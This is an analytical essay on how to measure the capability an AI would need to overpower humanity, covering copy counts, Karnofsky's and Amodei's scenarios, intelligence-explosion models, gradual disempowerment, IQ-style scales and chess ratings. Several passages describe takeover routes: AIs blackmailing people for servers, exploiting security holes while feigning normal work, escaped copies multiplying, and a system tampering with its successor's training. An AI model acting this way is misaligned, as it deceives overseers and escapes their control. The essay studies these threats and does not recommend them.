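In 2022 Karnofsky had to rely on an estimate based on the processing power of the brain. Researchers can now count the tokens (words or pieces of words) that language models produce. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's models were generating about 19 trillion tokens a day. Human thought runs at about 240,000 tokens per eight-hour day, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million workers. But GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a programming task that takes a person an hour. On that basis, the output would equal that of between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods into an estimate of 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Dividing the processing power of the same hardware by that of a brain gives only about 100,000.

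GPT-5 could do only some of the tasks that people do, so these were not 7 million human-level workers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, made a similar calculation for AI researchers. They divided 10 trillion tokens a day by the 500,000 that models used on research tasks lasting up to a working day, which gave 20 million researchers at one company, give or take a factor of ten. They assumed that an expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as current systems do.

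Running costs go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware, but a calculation based on last year's costs could still be off several-fold. Karnofsky's date is outdated too. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a later check against data from 2020 to 2025, which found that Cotra had underestimated the growth of effective compute (training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms). Correcting this makes her forecast earlier.

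Demand may limit the population more than hardware does. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) bases its estimate on the uses people might have for AI systems with traits such as agency and personality, and finds that there could be hundreds of millions of them by the early 2030s. It treats people's interest in having such systems, and their comfort with them, as a tighter limit than computing power.

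### From numbers to power

Karnofsky sets aside whether AIs would want to attack anyone. He asks readers to suppose that, for some odd reason, people keep building AIs that work together to overthrow humanity. He compares these AIs to a large, fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

People could respond by switching off the servers. Karnofsky agrees that this would make things harder for the AIs, which would need somewhere safe to operate. They might persuade or blackmail people into renting property and servers for them, or exploit security holes in a company's computers and make it look as though they were still doing their jobs. From such a base they could earn money, develop weapons and build robots. If people had deployed only a few AIs, there would be plenty of spare computing power, and a single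 escaped copy could rent or steal enough to multiply. In 2026, AI agents being tested reached real systems without permission.

By Karnofsky's own figures, working-age people would still outnumber the AIs by about 15 to 1. But he treats 300 million AIs as a starting point. Each copy might have the skills of an unusually well-paid scientist or trader, and its earnings could pay for more hardware, so he thinks the population could soon reach billions. The argument therefore depends on people failing to stop this growth. It depends even more on the AIs acting together. Karnofsky rejects the hope that AIs belonging to different companies and governments would hold one another in check, because he thinks only the total strength of AIs and humans matters. That is true if the AIs share a goal or can strike a bargain against people, but any that remain loyal to their owners would add to the strength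 of the human side.

### The argument over human-level AGI

*How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?*, a post from August 2022, begins with a remark by Soares and considers a world in which AI reaches about human level and then improves only slowly. Its guess is that such systems would be deadly, although researchers might hope to study them in reasonable safety.

In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (Soares and Bensinger, 2022), Soares thought the first AGI might be too complicated and messy to improve itself much, yet still able to "crack nanotech well enough to kill all humans". Deep learning, the method behind present systems, had persuaded him that people might stumble into building such a machine without understanding it. But he also thought it plausible that recursive self-improvement, the process behind Good's intelligence explosion, would come early.

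Soares was talking about the order in which an AI might gain two abilities. An AI that could invent lethal nanotechnology would be well beyond human engineers in at least one field, so his remark does not establish that human-level ability is enough. The post's argument that it is enough also relies on numbers and speed. Its author imagines a colony of "ems", human minds running as software. They would share values and so might cooperate extraordinarily well. They could test drugs and brain surgery on copies of themselves, and run many fast virtual laboratories. Yudkowsky is said to believe that ems of genius level could "very likely" make themselves clever enough for runaway self-improvement. The post's author thinks work on nanotechnology would probably be enough without runaway self-improvement, provided the AI could take over its servers and run many fast copies.

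One reader went further, claiming that a single AI with the abilities of an ambitious, charismatic and methodical person could plausibly kill everyone without copying itself. The reader took little comfort from the fact that nobody has exterminated humanity, because hardly anyone has patiently tried. Another reader answered that very few of the people who tried to exterminate particular groups succeeded, though a third thought it more important that some had.

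A different critic objected that the post had changed its assumptions. An AI equal to all of humanity, with perfect coordination, "is literally a superintelligence", the critic wrote. The critic is right that the term applies, since Bostrom counted fast minds and large collectives as forms of superintelligence. But the danger remains, because a developer could still create the whole colony by training one human-level system and copying it.

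The same critic saw no reason to assume that early systems would be fast. Computers might reach human intelligence but run fifty times slower than people for decades, and somebody would probably pay for such a system before it could work at a decent speed. At a fiftieth of human speed, the 320 million copies in Karnofsky's calculation would do the work of about 6 million people, and each copy would need nearly a year for a plan that takes one person a week. Language models now write faster than people, so such slowness looks less likely for current kinds of systems, although they can still be slow and expensive on hard problems.

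Another reply was that the comparison with people may not hold. Evolution favored humans who could make long plans and gain power over others, but an AI's training might not favor these abilities. An AI could then match people on most tests but be much worse at taking over.

### "A country of geniuses in a datacenter"

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, describes the danger in similar terms. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) defines "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can use a computer as a remote worker would, and can carry out tasks lasting days or weeks. The resources used to train it could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The essay is mainly about the good these systems could do, and it lists things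 that would slow them down, such as experiments that take a fixed amount of time.

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), treats the same country as a security threat. He imagines 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, who can take ten mental steps for every one that other countries take. He thinks they would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world", by force or through influence, if they chose to. He notes that people once worried about Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union for the same reason. He considers it critical to ask whether they would make that choice, and he rejects the claim that powerful AI is bound to seek power.

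Fifty million people working ten times as fast would do about as much work as 500 million at ordinary speed, which is close to Karnofsky's figure. But each citizen of Amodei's "country of geniuses" is also more capable than the best humans. Because his image combines ability, number and speed, someone who finds it frightening may not know which of the three they are reacting to. The image gives more support to the view that a country of geniuses would be dangerous than to the view that a country of ordinary professionals would be.

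### Skill at AI research

An intelligence explosion might require only skill at AI research. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk, uses the term "seed AI" for a system with enough programming skill to start one. Karnofsky's term, PASTA, refers to AI that can automate scientific and technological research, and neither kind of system has to be an AGI.

Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, examine whether automated AI research would speed itself up. In their model, A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour:

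growth of A per unit of time = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A larger λ means extra researchers speed up progress more, and a larger β means finding new ideas gets harder more quickly. Once AIs do all the research, E rises in proportion to A, because better software yields more research labour. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

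Averaging published estimates for three fields of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality would then take 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, the second would take 3.4 and the third 2.6, and after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as at the start. The estimates are uncertain, and for two of the three fields the 90 per cent intervals include values at which progress would slow down. The model also ignores shortages of data and of computing power for experiments. Chan and colleagues report that if experiments need proportionally more computation as models grow, the limited evidence suggests that software alone could not produce an explosion.

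The calculation applies only once AIs can do all AI research, including the parts that are hardest to automate. This requirement is narrower than AGI but still demanding. Chan and colleagues judge that AI had not yet raised research productivity enough to set off an explosion, though newer systems were probably getting close. They note that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

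Developers would want an AI that met this requirement to work on the next model, so it would not have to defeat anyone or even escape. It might be harmless itself, but its successors could be dangerous, and people who had stopped doing the research might lose the expertise to notice that something was wrong with the new models. A hostile system could also tamper with its successor's training. Skill at AI research is therefore a useful early warning sign, because it could appear well before any AI could take over by itself.

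### Harm without a superior mind

Other arguments require neither superior intelligence nor a plan to take over. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could permanently lose control of their future even if AI improved steadily and no AI conspired against them.

The argument starts from the fact that economies and governments depend on people. In the United States, around 60 per cent of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy. Businesses make what people want because people have wages to spend. Governments have reason to look after citizens who pay taxes and staff the army and the civil service. If AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for people in nearly all of these roles, those reasons weaken. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would have less need to please voters.

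Any firm or country that kept people in charge could fall behind its competitors, and companies that grew rich from AI could use their money to influence politics and culture. At first people might live well while they lost their say in how the economy used its resources. Later they might be unable to afford land, energy or food. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even brutal regimes needed people and tended to collapse if they failed to feed them, but a fully automated state might not need people and could survive without feeding them.

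No single AI in this account has to outwit anybody, so the required level of ability looks low. The required breadth is very large, though, because AI must compete with people in almost every role that gives them influence. A system with a few superhuman skills and many gaps could not do that. Gradual disempowerment may therefore need something close to AGI, but nothing more intelligent. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they also assume uninterrupted technological progress.

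Much simpler systems can do harm on a smaller scale. DialecticEel (2022), in *Misalignment Harms Can Be Caused by Low Intelligence Systems*, gives the example of a social media recommender that tries to maximise time spent on a site. The post estimates the recommender's total effect on a person as the average strength of its influence multiplied by the length of exposure, and neither term requires a complicated algorithm. If some article could persuade every reader to give all their money to one company, a very basic program would soon learn to show it to everyone. A commenter objected that the hard part would be writing the article. DialecticEel replied that people have an incentive to try, because the site rewards them with an audience. People supply most of the cleverness in this example, so the harm is weak evidence of the program's intelligence, and it falls far short of a takeover.

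### Copies and speed in a measure of intelligence

Bostrom counted the number and speed of systems as part of superintelligence. This helps in judging whether people could win a conflict with AI, but it is a poor way to measure a model. A company that bought twice as many chips could run twice as many copies of the same model. If that raised the model's intelligence score, nobody could tell from the score whether the company had made a better AI or just bought more chips.

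Copies also do not replace ability at a fixed rate. Suppose one copy has a probability p of solving a problem, and N copies try independently:

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each copy of a system has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem, and the copies succeed or fail independently, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one of 300 copies will solve it. Adding copies doesn't help if each has no chance. Real copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so they would do worse than this calculation suggests, and somebody still has to recognise the right answer. On work that divides easily, such as searching millions of files for security holes, extra copies help almost in proportion to their number.

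Forecasts often treat an improvement in the quality of AI systems as equivalent to an increase in their number. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that AI research labour is growing 25-fold a year, compared with at most 4 per cent for human researchers. It multiplies 10-fold growth in effective training compute, which mostly makes models better, by 2.5-fold growth in the computation available to run them. Chan and colleagues make a similar conversion in their model and call it potentially questionable, since a huge number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius.

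Speed is harder to separate from intelligence because it changes what a single copy can finish before a deadline, and it already raises scores on human IQ tests. But an AI's speed depends on its hardware and on how much its owner will pay. A clear description would give the ability of one copy at a stated cost and time limit, and separately list how many copies somebody could run and how fast. Anyone judging whether a takeover is possible would then have to combine these figures with an estimate of how well the copies cooperate. The 2022 argument assumes near-perfect cooperation, but a colony whose members repeated one another's work would be much weaker than its size suggests.

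## Attempts to express dangerous AI as an IQ or a multiple of human differences

People who write about AI risk have described the ability of one copy of an AI in IQ points, the unit most readers know, discussing systems with IQs of 250, 300, 1000 and 3000. Under the usual formula, there is nobody left to compare with above about 195, so anyone who uses a higher number has to supply a new rule for what it means. The simplest rule is to imagine a larger population. Other writers convert computing power into IQ points, or place the AI above the best people by some multiple of the gap between them and ordinary people.

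### Extending the scale by rarity

An IQ of 250 is ten standard deviations above the mean, a level that one person in about 10^23 would reach. One person in 10^40 would reach an IQ of 300. An IQ of 1000 is 60 standard deviations above the mean, and one person in roughly 10^784 would reach it, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms.

Lubkin (2015), in *What would an IQ of 500 or 1000 look like?*, doubted that such populations would help. Human biology presumably has a limit, and if the best person in 10^12 had already reached it, the best in 10^30 would be no smarter. He also argued from the low end of the scale. If the curve is symmetrical, everyone above the mean has a counterpart equally far below it, and he saw no point in distinguishing an IQ of 10 from one of 15. The counterpart of an IQ of 250 would be −50, a score nobody has.

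*What AI scores (while we can still keep score)*, an essay from 2026, avoids imaginary people by counting how many real ones can match a machine at mathematics. It uses school competitions in the United States, where about 4.1 million people are born each year, and ends with the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO):

| Achievement | Americans per year | Rarity | IQ equivalent | First AI to match it |
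|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifying for the AIME, a national contest | 7,000 | 1 in 600 | 144 | OpenAI's o1 (2024) |
| A place on the IMO team | 6 | 1 in 680,000 | 170 | AlphaProof (2024) |
| IMO gold medal | 5 | 1 in 820,000 | 171 | Gemini Deep Think (2025) |
| Perfect IMO score | 0.5 | 1 in 8 million | 177 | Two Chinese systems (2026) |

The upper figures depend partly on the competition's rules. Each country may send only six people, and if five of them usually win gold, some who narrowly missed the team could probably have won it too. If fifty Americans a year were good enough to win gold, the IQ equivalent of a gold medal would fall from 171 to 163. Many talented people also never enter. The scale ends at a perfect score, so it cannot distinguish an AI that just manages one from an AI that finds the problems trivial.

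IQ figures become confusing even slightly above the human record. Writers who hope to enhance human intelligence sometimes discuss people seven standard deviations above the mean (+7), or an IQ of 205. In one such discussion, a participant guessed that another writer's +7 was about the same as their own +6.5, though neither had ever seen an example of such a person.

### Converting computing power into IQ points

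A 2026 proposal ties IQ to the computation used to train an AI instead of to the rarity of a score. Its author starts from the tests that researchers give to successive models. On each test, scores climb slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach 100 per cent. Scores on a typical test rise from under 10 per cent to over 90 per cent in six months to two years, or about a year on average.

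Effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, so the author replaces the years on the graph with orders of magnitude of effective compute. Scores on each test then follow a logistic curve, the shape used in item response theory, and models climb it with about one order of magnitude more effective compute.

People climb a similar curve on each question of an IQ test. By the author's estimate, the chance of a right answer goes from 10 to 90 per cent over 25 IQ points on some questions and 70 or more on others, and 50 is a fair average. If an order of magnitude takes an AI up the same stretch of curve that 50 IQ points take a person up, the two are worth the same, and

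IQ = 100 + 50 × log₁₀(C / C₁₀₀)

where C is the effective compute that went into training the system and C₁₀₀ is the amount that would produce an IQ of 100. Every tenfold increase adds 50 points. The author calls 50 a guess and gives a range of 25 to 100.

This proposal has much in its favor. A scale based on computing power can continue past 195, where a scale based on ranking people runs out of people, and developers can estimate computing power. A logarithmic scale also fits recent progress. Over five years effective compute grew about 100,000-fold, but progress on tests looked fast and fairly steady, with one test after another going from impossible to easy. A scale proportional to compute would place nearly all of that progress in the last year. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had already written in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence roughly equals the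 logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. The proposal also reports that IQ scores based on rank agree closely with scores based on item response theory between about 70 and 145. If so, a 50-point difference means much the same at the top of that range as at the bottom.

Under the formula, going from an IQ of 100 to 1000 would take 18 orders of magnitude more effective compute and about nine more of training data. The author expects perhaps five orders of magnitude of compute from better processors before they reach the Landauer limit, the least heat that ordinary computing can give off when it erases a bit. Better algorithms might supply another five. The remaining eight would have to come from building and powering more hardware, and data centres already use around 1 per cent of the world's electricity.

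The author also estimates an upper limit. Surrounding the sun with computers and using all of its power might provide 25 orders of magnitude more computing power than today's AI chips, which would add about 1,250 IQ points. Allowing for better algorithms and more exotic hardware, the author puts the highest IQ that anyone could build in the solar system at around 2000, which rules out the 3000 that some people mention. For the early 2030s, the author expects something like 300 to 500, and only in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and so produce its own training material.

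*LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* (2023) explains why training material might limit how intelligent language models become. ("Foom" is slang for an intelligence explosion.) A language model learns to imitate the people who wrote its training text, and nobody with an IQ of 1000 has ever written anything. An enormous model might therefore only become extremely good at imitating average people. Under generous assumptions, it could extrapolate from human writers to an IQ of 240. To go further, systems at that level would have to write the equivalent of a new internet for their successors to learn from. This obstacle would exist whatever scale people used, but it would be smaller wherever a machine can check its own work.

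### How much the exchange rate matters

The result depends almost entirely on the number of IQ points per order of magnitude. The table starts from an IQ of 100 and uses three rates, the lowest of which is close to estimates from tests of actual models.

| Target IQ | Orders of magnitude at 20 points each | At 50 points each | At 100 points each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 7.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 300 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
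| 1000 | 45 | 18 | 9 |
| 3000 | 145 | 58 | 29 |

As long as effective compute grows tenfold a year, an AI would go from an average IQ to an IQ of 250 in eighteen months at the highest rate of IQ gain and seven and a half years at the lowest. The lowest rate would require a million times as much effective compute as the highest.

The maximum possible IQ also depends on how many points each order of magnitude of improvement adds. Suppose the best systems today have an IQ of 130 and that hardware and algorithms together can improve by 30 orders of magnitude. If each adds 20 points, the limit is 730, and an IQ of 1000 is physically impossible. If each adds 100, the limit is 3130, which just allows the IQ of 3000 that the author rejected.

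Even the range of 25 to 100 points per order of magnitude may be too narrow. The rate is the estimated width of the human curve divided by that of the AI curve. The AI width varies from half an order of magnitude to two across tests, and the human width varies from 25 IQ points to 70 or more across questions. Combining the extremes gives 12.5 to 140 points per order of magnitude. The average widths should vary less, but nobody has measured both on the same questions. The author suggests doing so with unpublished questions that people and a range of models would both answer.

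Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median guess of six orders of magnitude of progress in the first year after AIs take over AI research. At 50 IQ points per order of magnitude, that would be 300 points. But a developer can also use better algorithms to run more copies or to run them faster, and gains used that way can't also make each copy more intelligent.

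The 2026 proposal uses a separate rate for the computation needed to run a model, about 100 IQ points per tenfold increase, because a model that takes ten times as much computation to train typically takes only about three times as much to run. Hardware that could run a million AIs with an IQ of 140 could therefore run about 3 million with an IQ of 90.

### IQ tests given to AI models

TrackingAI, a project run by Maxim Lott, regularly gives AI models two IQ tests. One is a puzzle test that Mensa Norway offers publicly online. The other is an "offline" test whose questions are meant not to be on the internet, so that models cannot have learned the answers in training.

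The public and offline tests give very different results. In April 2025, CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reported that OpenAI's o3 model had scored 136 on the public test and 116 on the offline one. The older GPT-4o scored 95 and 64, respectively. Both tests are supposed to put the average person at 100, so a gap of 20 or 30 points is a good reason to distrust the public score. Headlines still use the public score, as in CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* in 2026.

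Scores also depend on the format of the puzzles. In June 2025, o3 scored 133 on puzzles given in words and 86 on the same puzzles given as pictures. By the usual norms, the first score is in the top 2 per cent of people and the second is in the bottom fifth. The scores are unstable as well. That month, Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025) used TrackingAI data to give Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet an IQ of 127, while another copy of the ranking gave it 118. That autumn, IBTimes UK's *Grok-4 Hits 126 IQ and Challenges Gemini 3 Pro* warned that small variations could change the order of the top models.

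A rival site, AI IQ, estimates models' IQs by its own method. In May 2026, VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* reported that the site ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 first at about 136, with models from Anthropic and Google within a few points. The highest TrackingAI score in the article was 145, for a version of Grok.

TrackingAI's newest offline IQ scores are 130 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 113 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, both 2026 models. In the same year, two AI systems reached the mathematical achievement that corresponds to 177 on the competition ladder. The 47-point gap between that figure and Opus 5's score comes from choosing a different task.

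The best offline scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in the first half of 2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. Altman gave a similar figure in early 2025, when he said, as a loose impression and not as science, that AI seemed to gain about one standard deviation of IQ each year. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, that is also 15 to 20 points per order of magnitude of compute, well under half of the proposal's figure.

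Its author calls the measured rate a lower bound, because AIs have uneven ability profiles. Some questions on an IQ test are easy for an AI and others unusually hard, so its total score rises slowly over a long period even though its ability on any one question rises quickly. The effect is real, but after correcting for it, the 50-point figure describes an AI with a human-like profile, which the author admits nobody knows how to build. An AI that attempted a takeover would still have the gaps in its actual profile.

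Comparing models of different sizes is a second way to check the formula. A commenter on the proposal pointed out that GLM-5.3 Flash, a Chinese model, is a bit less than half the size of the full GLM-5.3 but does not seem anywhere near 30 points less intelligent. The formula predicts a gap of about 37 points. Developers usually make such small models by distillation, which means training them on a larger model's outputs. The author replied that distillation lets a developer concentrate on the skills customers want and get more out of each unit of training, so the usual relation between size and training no longer holds.

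The author then compared Opus 5 with Sonnet 5. Opus costs 2.5 times as much per token. If price is proportional to size, and training computation to the square of size, Opus took about six times as much computation to train, or 0.8 of an order of magnitude more. At 50 points per order of magnitude, Opus should score 40 points higher. On the offline test it scores 17 points higher, or about 21 points per order of magnitude. Both models could have been distilled from a larger one, which might explain this result too. But the trend over time and the comparison between sizes both give about 20 points per order of magnitude, and the case for 50 depends on reasons to discount them.

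### Whether the logarithm is a natural unit

Another commenter objected to the first step because they thought the curves would look much the same however fast AI was improving. Test designers do not release a test that AIs already pass, and they try to make it hard enough to last a while. Any score that starts near zero and cannot exceed 100 per cent will rise more slowly as it nears the top.

The author answered that the logarithm still gives the simplest description, because the curves are symmetrical and about equally wide. This is a fair reason to plot AI progress against the logarithm of compute. It is a weaker justification for the exchange rate, which depends on the width of those curves, because a test designer can widen a curve by mixing easy and hard questions.

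The deeper difficulty is in item response theory itself. Suppose ability θ is the logarithm of some other quantity A, and difficulty b is the logarithm of D. The formula for the chance of a right answer becomes

P(right answer) = A / (A + D)

This version predicts exactly the same results as the original. Three people with θ of 1, 2 and 3 have abilities A of 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, so the equal steps between them now grow. No set of test answers can show which version is true. The agreement between rank-based IQ and item response theory doesn't settle the question, because each gets its even spacing from a curve that psychologists chose.

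Some psychologists would say that a bell curve is a natural choice. If intelligence is the sum of many small independent influences, such as genes and experiences, it would follow a bell curve even without anyone adjusting the scores to fit one, and a standard deviation would be a reasonable unit. Clearer Thinking, a group that studies reasoning, found that the combined scores in its study of intelligence fitted a bell curve well. It could not tell how much of the fit came from intelligence and how much from averaging many tests, which tends to produce a bell curve anyway.

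The proposal accepts any measure that preserves the order as valid and argues only that the logarithm is more informative. Another statement of the logarithmic view concedes that the comparison with IQ is unjustified, because the common IQ scales are either built to follow a normal distribution or are ratios of ages, but it still treats a logarithmic model as passable within the human range.

Other measures give a very different impression of the same progress:

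| Measure | Effect of ten times the training compute |
|---|---|
| IQ, on the 2026 proposal | Adds 50 points |
| Accuracy at predicting text | Multiplies it by 1.12 |
| IQ, if it is proportional to a model's size | Raises an IQ of 100 to about 316 |
| Capability, if it is proportional to training compute | Multiplies it by 10 |

The second row follows from Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, which defines accuracy as the reciprocal of a model's error and finds that it grows as the twentieth root of compute. Doubling accuracy therefore takes about a million times the compute. The 18 orders of magnitude of compute between an IQ of 100 and one of 1000 would make a model about eight times as accurate, but nobody knows what such a model could do.

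The third row is an extrapolation from *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM*, which assumes that a model able to imitate someone with an IQ of 240 needs at least 2.4 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as one for an IQ of 100. Going from 100 to 240 takes about six times the training compute at that minimum, and about 630 times under the logarithmic formula. The 2.4 is a ratio of two IQs, which has no meaning, and according to the post the real requirement is probably higher.

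Human brains also fit the logarithmic formula poorly. It treats the 90-point difference between IQs of 55 and 145 as equivalent to about 60 times the effective compute, but brains vary far less than that in size or energy use. In *Scaling laws vs individual differences*, Beren (2022) had already asked why people with similar brains differ so widely in ability when, in machine learning, each constant improvement requires multiplying the data or the size of the model. Those who replied suggested causes besides size, such as the insulation of nerve fibres, the health of cells and harmful mutations.

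The 2026 proposal suggests that some brains might use better algorithms, or devote more of their neurons to the abstract thinking that IQ tests measure. Either could be true, but then IQ differences among people would come mostly from something other than computation, and there would be less reason to expect IQ to rise at a fixed rate with computation.

### An IQ of 250 and a takeover

The proposal's author thinks that an AI with an IQ of only 250 could probably take over the world if its developers had failed to give it suitable goals. The argument is based on the difference between two IQs, not their ratio. If an extra 50 points raise someone's chance of answering a question correctly from 10 to 90 per cent, they multiply the odds of success by 81. An extra 100 points multiply the odds by 81 twice, so there are questions that the weaker party gets right 1.2 per cent of the time and the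 stronger party 98.8 per cent.

The author imagines ten opponents with IQs of 100, 200 and so on up to 1000, each of which reliably beats the one before and loses to the next. An AI with an IQ of 250 would have the same advantage over a team of people with IQs of 150. An AI that could choose where to fight, or make the conflict complicated enough, would look for problems that the more intelligent side reliably wins.

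In chess, the same change in odds corresponds to about 1,500 Elo points. Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* gives the average player a rating of 1500 and Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human ever, a peak of 2882. A hundred IQ points would thus be a slightly larger advantage than Carlsen has over an average player. But this holds only if the outcome of a conflict depends on intelligence as strongly as the answer to an IQ question does. Wars and business rivalries also depend on resources, numbers and luck, and the proposal has no data on how strongly intelligence affects them.

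Having more people can make up for a smaller IQ gap. By the same curve, someone who solves a problem half the time is about 34 IQ points above someone who solves it one time in twenty. If fourteen people at the lower level tried independently, there would be an even chance that at least one succeeded. Making up a 100-point gap would take far more people.

The figure of 250 IQ points is therefore a judgement about conflict. The formula would give the same costs per point if the dangerous level were 200 or 400. It may be more useful for estimating time. At 50 points a year, an AI would go from roughly equal to its overseers to 100 points above them in two years, or in six months if AI research sped up fourfold. The author worries that safety research could not keep up. At the 20 points a year that TrackingAI's results suggest, this would take five years.

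### Superintelligence as a multiple of the gap between experts

Forecasters who want to avoid IQ can still use differences between people as a ruler. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a model of how fast AI might advance, defines superintelligence this way. The gap between a superintelligence and the best humans must be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks:

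superintelligence = best human + 2 × (best human − median professional)

The definition is appealing because people already have some sense of the smaller gap. A reader who knows what separates an ordinary physicist from Einstein can try to imagine going twice as far again. The definition also applies to one task at a time, so it does not require a single scale of intelligence.

Expressing an AI's ability as a multiple of human differences requires a unit for each task, and most tasks have none. The AI Futures Project explains how it would create one for the milestone of a superintelligent AI researcher. It would imagine an unlimited number of researchers produced by the same process as the real ones, as if on parallel Earths. It would then find the AI's percentile among them and convert that into standard deviations above the median, as IQ tests do.

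Suppose a company has 100 researchers and the best is at the 99th percentile, 2.33 standard deviations above the median. A superintelligent researcher must then be three times as far above the median, at 6.98 standard deviations, a level about one researcher in 700 billion would reach. If the company had 1,000 researchers and the best was one in a thousand, the requirement would rise to 9.27 standard deviations, or one researcher in 10^20, only because the company was larger. Nobody could check either level directly, so the forecasters extrapolate from how quickly AIs have passed through the human range on various measures.

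The IQ at which superintelligence starts under this definition depends heavily on the scores assumed for the best human and the median professional. If the best human has an IQ of 195 and the median professional 100, superintelligence starts at 385. If the best human is at 160, near the top of what ordinary tests can measure, and the median professional is at 115, it starts at 250.

Chess is a good place to try the definition because ratings already measure the gaps between players. *Superhuman isn't well specified* also observes that chess is one of the few activities where it can be clear whether a machine is superhuman. The best human would be Carlsen at his peak, and the reference player could be Grace's average player or her professional, rated 2200. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, puts a strong club player at 1800, and a player must reach 2500 to become a grandmaster.

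| Reference player | Rating | Rating of a chess superintelligence | Its odds against Carlsen at his peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average player | 1500 | 5646 | 8 million to 1 |
| Strong club player | 1800 | 5046 | 257,000 to 1 |
| Professional | 2200 | 4246 | 2,600 to 1 |
| Grandmaster | 2500 | 3646 | 81 to 1 |

The required rating rises by two points for every point the reference player's rating falls, so using club players as the reference instead of grandmasters raises it by 1,400 points. Stockfish, the strongest program, is rated about 3700. That is high enough to count as a chess superintelligence by the grandmaster standard, but more than 1,300 points too low by the club standard.

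Chess programs may never reach 5046, the rating that the club standard requires. CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) explains why chess ratings should have a maximum. A player who makes only perfect moves in half of her games and blunders in the rest would score at least 25 per cent against a perfect opponent, because she would break even in the first half and at worst lose the second. By the Elo formula, that puts her at most about 190 points below her opponent, so perfect play cannot be rated far above very good play. CITP cites research by Ken Regan that puts the maximum around 3600. Stockfish's present rating is a little higher, which suggests that the estimate was low or that ratings from different pools of players don't match, but 5046 would still be far out of reach.

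No machine, however capable, can be superintelligent in this sense at a task where the best human already performs close to the maximum. The AI Futures Project requires the margin at "virtually all" cognitive tasks, so its definition would have to exclude such tasks or count perfect performance as enough.

To address the problem of the reference group, the forecasters use a footnote to replace the actual median professional with a hypothetical one, the median of everyone who took the SAT (the American university entrance test) if all of them had trained professionally for the task. The answer then doesn't depend on how selective a profession is. For chess, this would mean giving millions of school-leavers a professional player's training and finding the median player. That person would probably be better than an average club player and worse than a grandmaster, but an error of 100 points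 in guessing their rating would move the threshold by 200 points.

None of these thresholds marks the point at which a machine starts to win. Chess programs were beating world champions long before any reached a rating of 3646. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* uses a stricter test, under which a superintelligence must understand the game better than every human in every position. It argues that Stockfish fails this test, though the program would still be about a 100 to 1 favorite against Carlsen at his best.

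## Mathematical measures that do not refer to people

IQ and multiples of the gap between experts both measure intelligence relative to people, and they become harder to interpret the further a machine is from human ability. Some theorists have therefore tried to define intelligence without mentioning people, using the mathematics of probability and computation. If one of these definitions gave usable numbers, someone could measure an AI, work out the score a takeover would require, and compare the two.

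### Optimization power in bits

Yudkowsky proposed a measure based on results in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). An agent that is good at getting what it prefers will produce outcomes that a random process would rarely match. To measure this, an observer lists the possible outcomes, ranks them by the agent's preferences, and finds the fraction that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved. Then

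optimization power = log₂(1 / fraction)

The unit is the bit, and each extra bit means that the agent hit a target half as large.

Suppose a thief opens a lock with 10,000 possible combinations on the first try. Only one combination in 10,000 would have done as well, so the feat is worth log₂(10,000), or about 13.3 bits. Bits from independent problems add up, so opening two such locks is worth 26.6 bits. An outcome short of the best also earns bits. A driver who picks the eighth-shortest of 1,024 routes is in the top 1/128, which is worth 7 bits.

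The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. A one-in-a-trillion result is only about 40 bits. Yudkowsky points out that someone shuffling a book's letters at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

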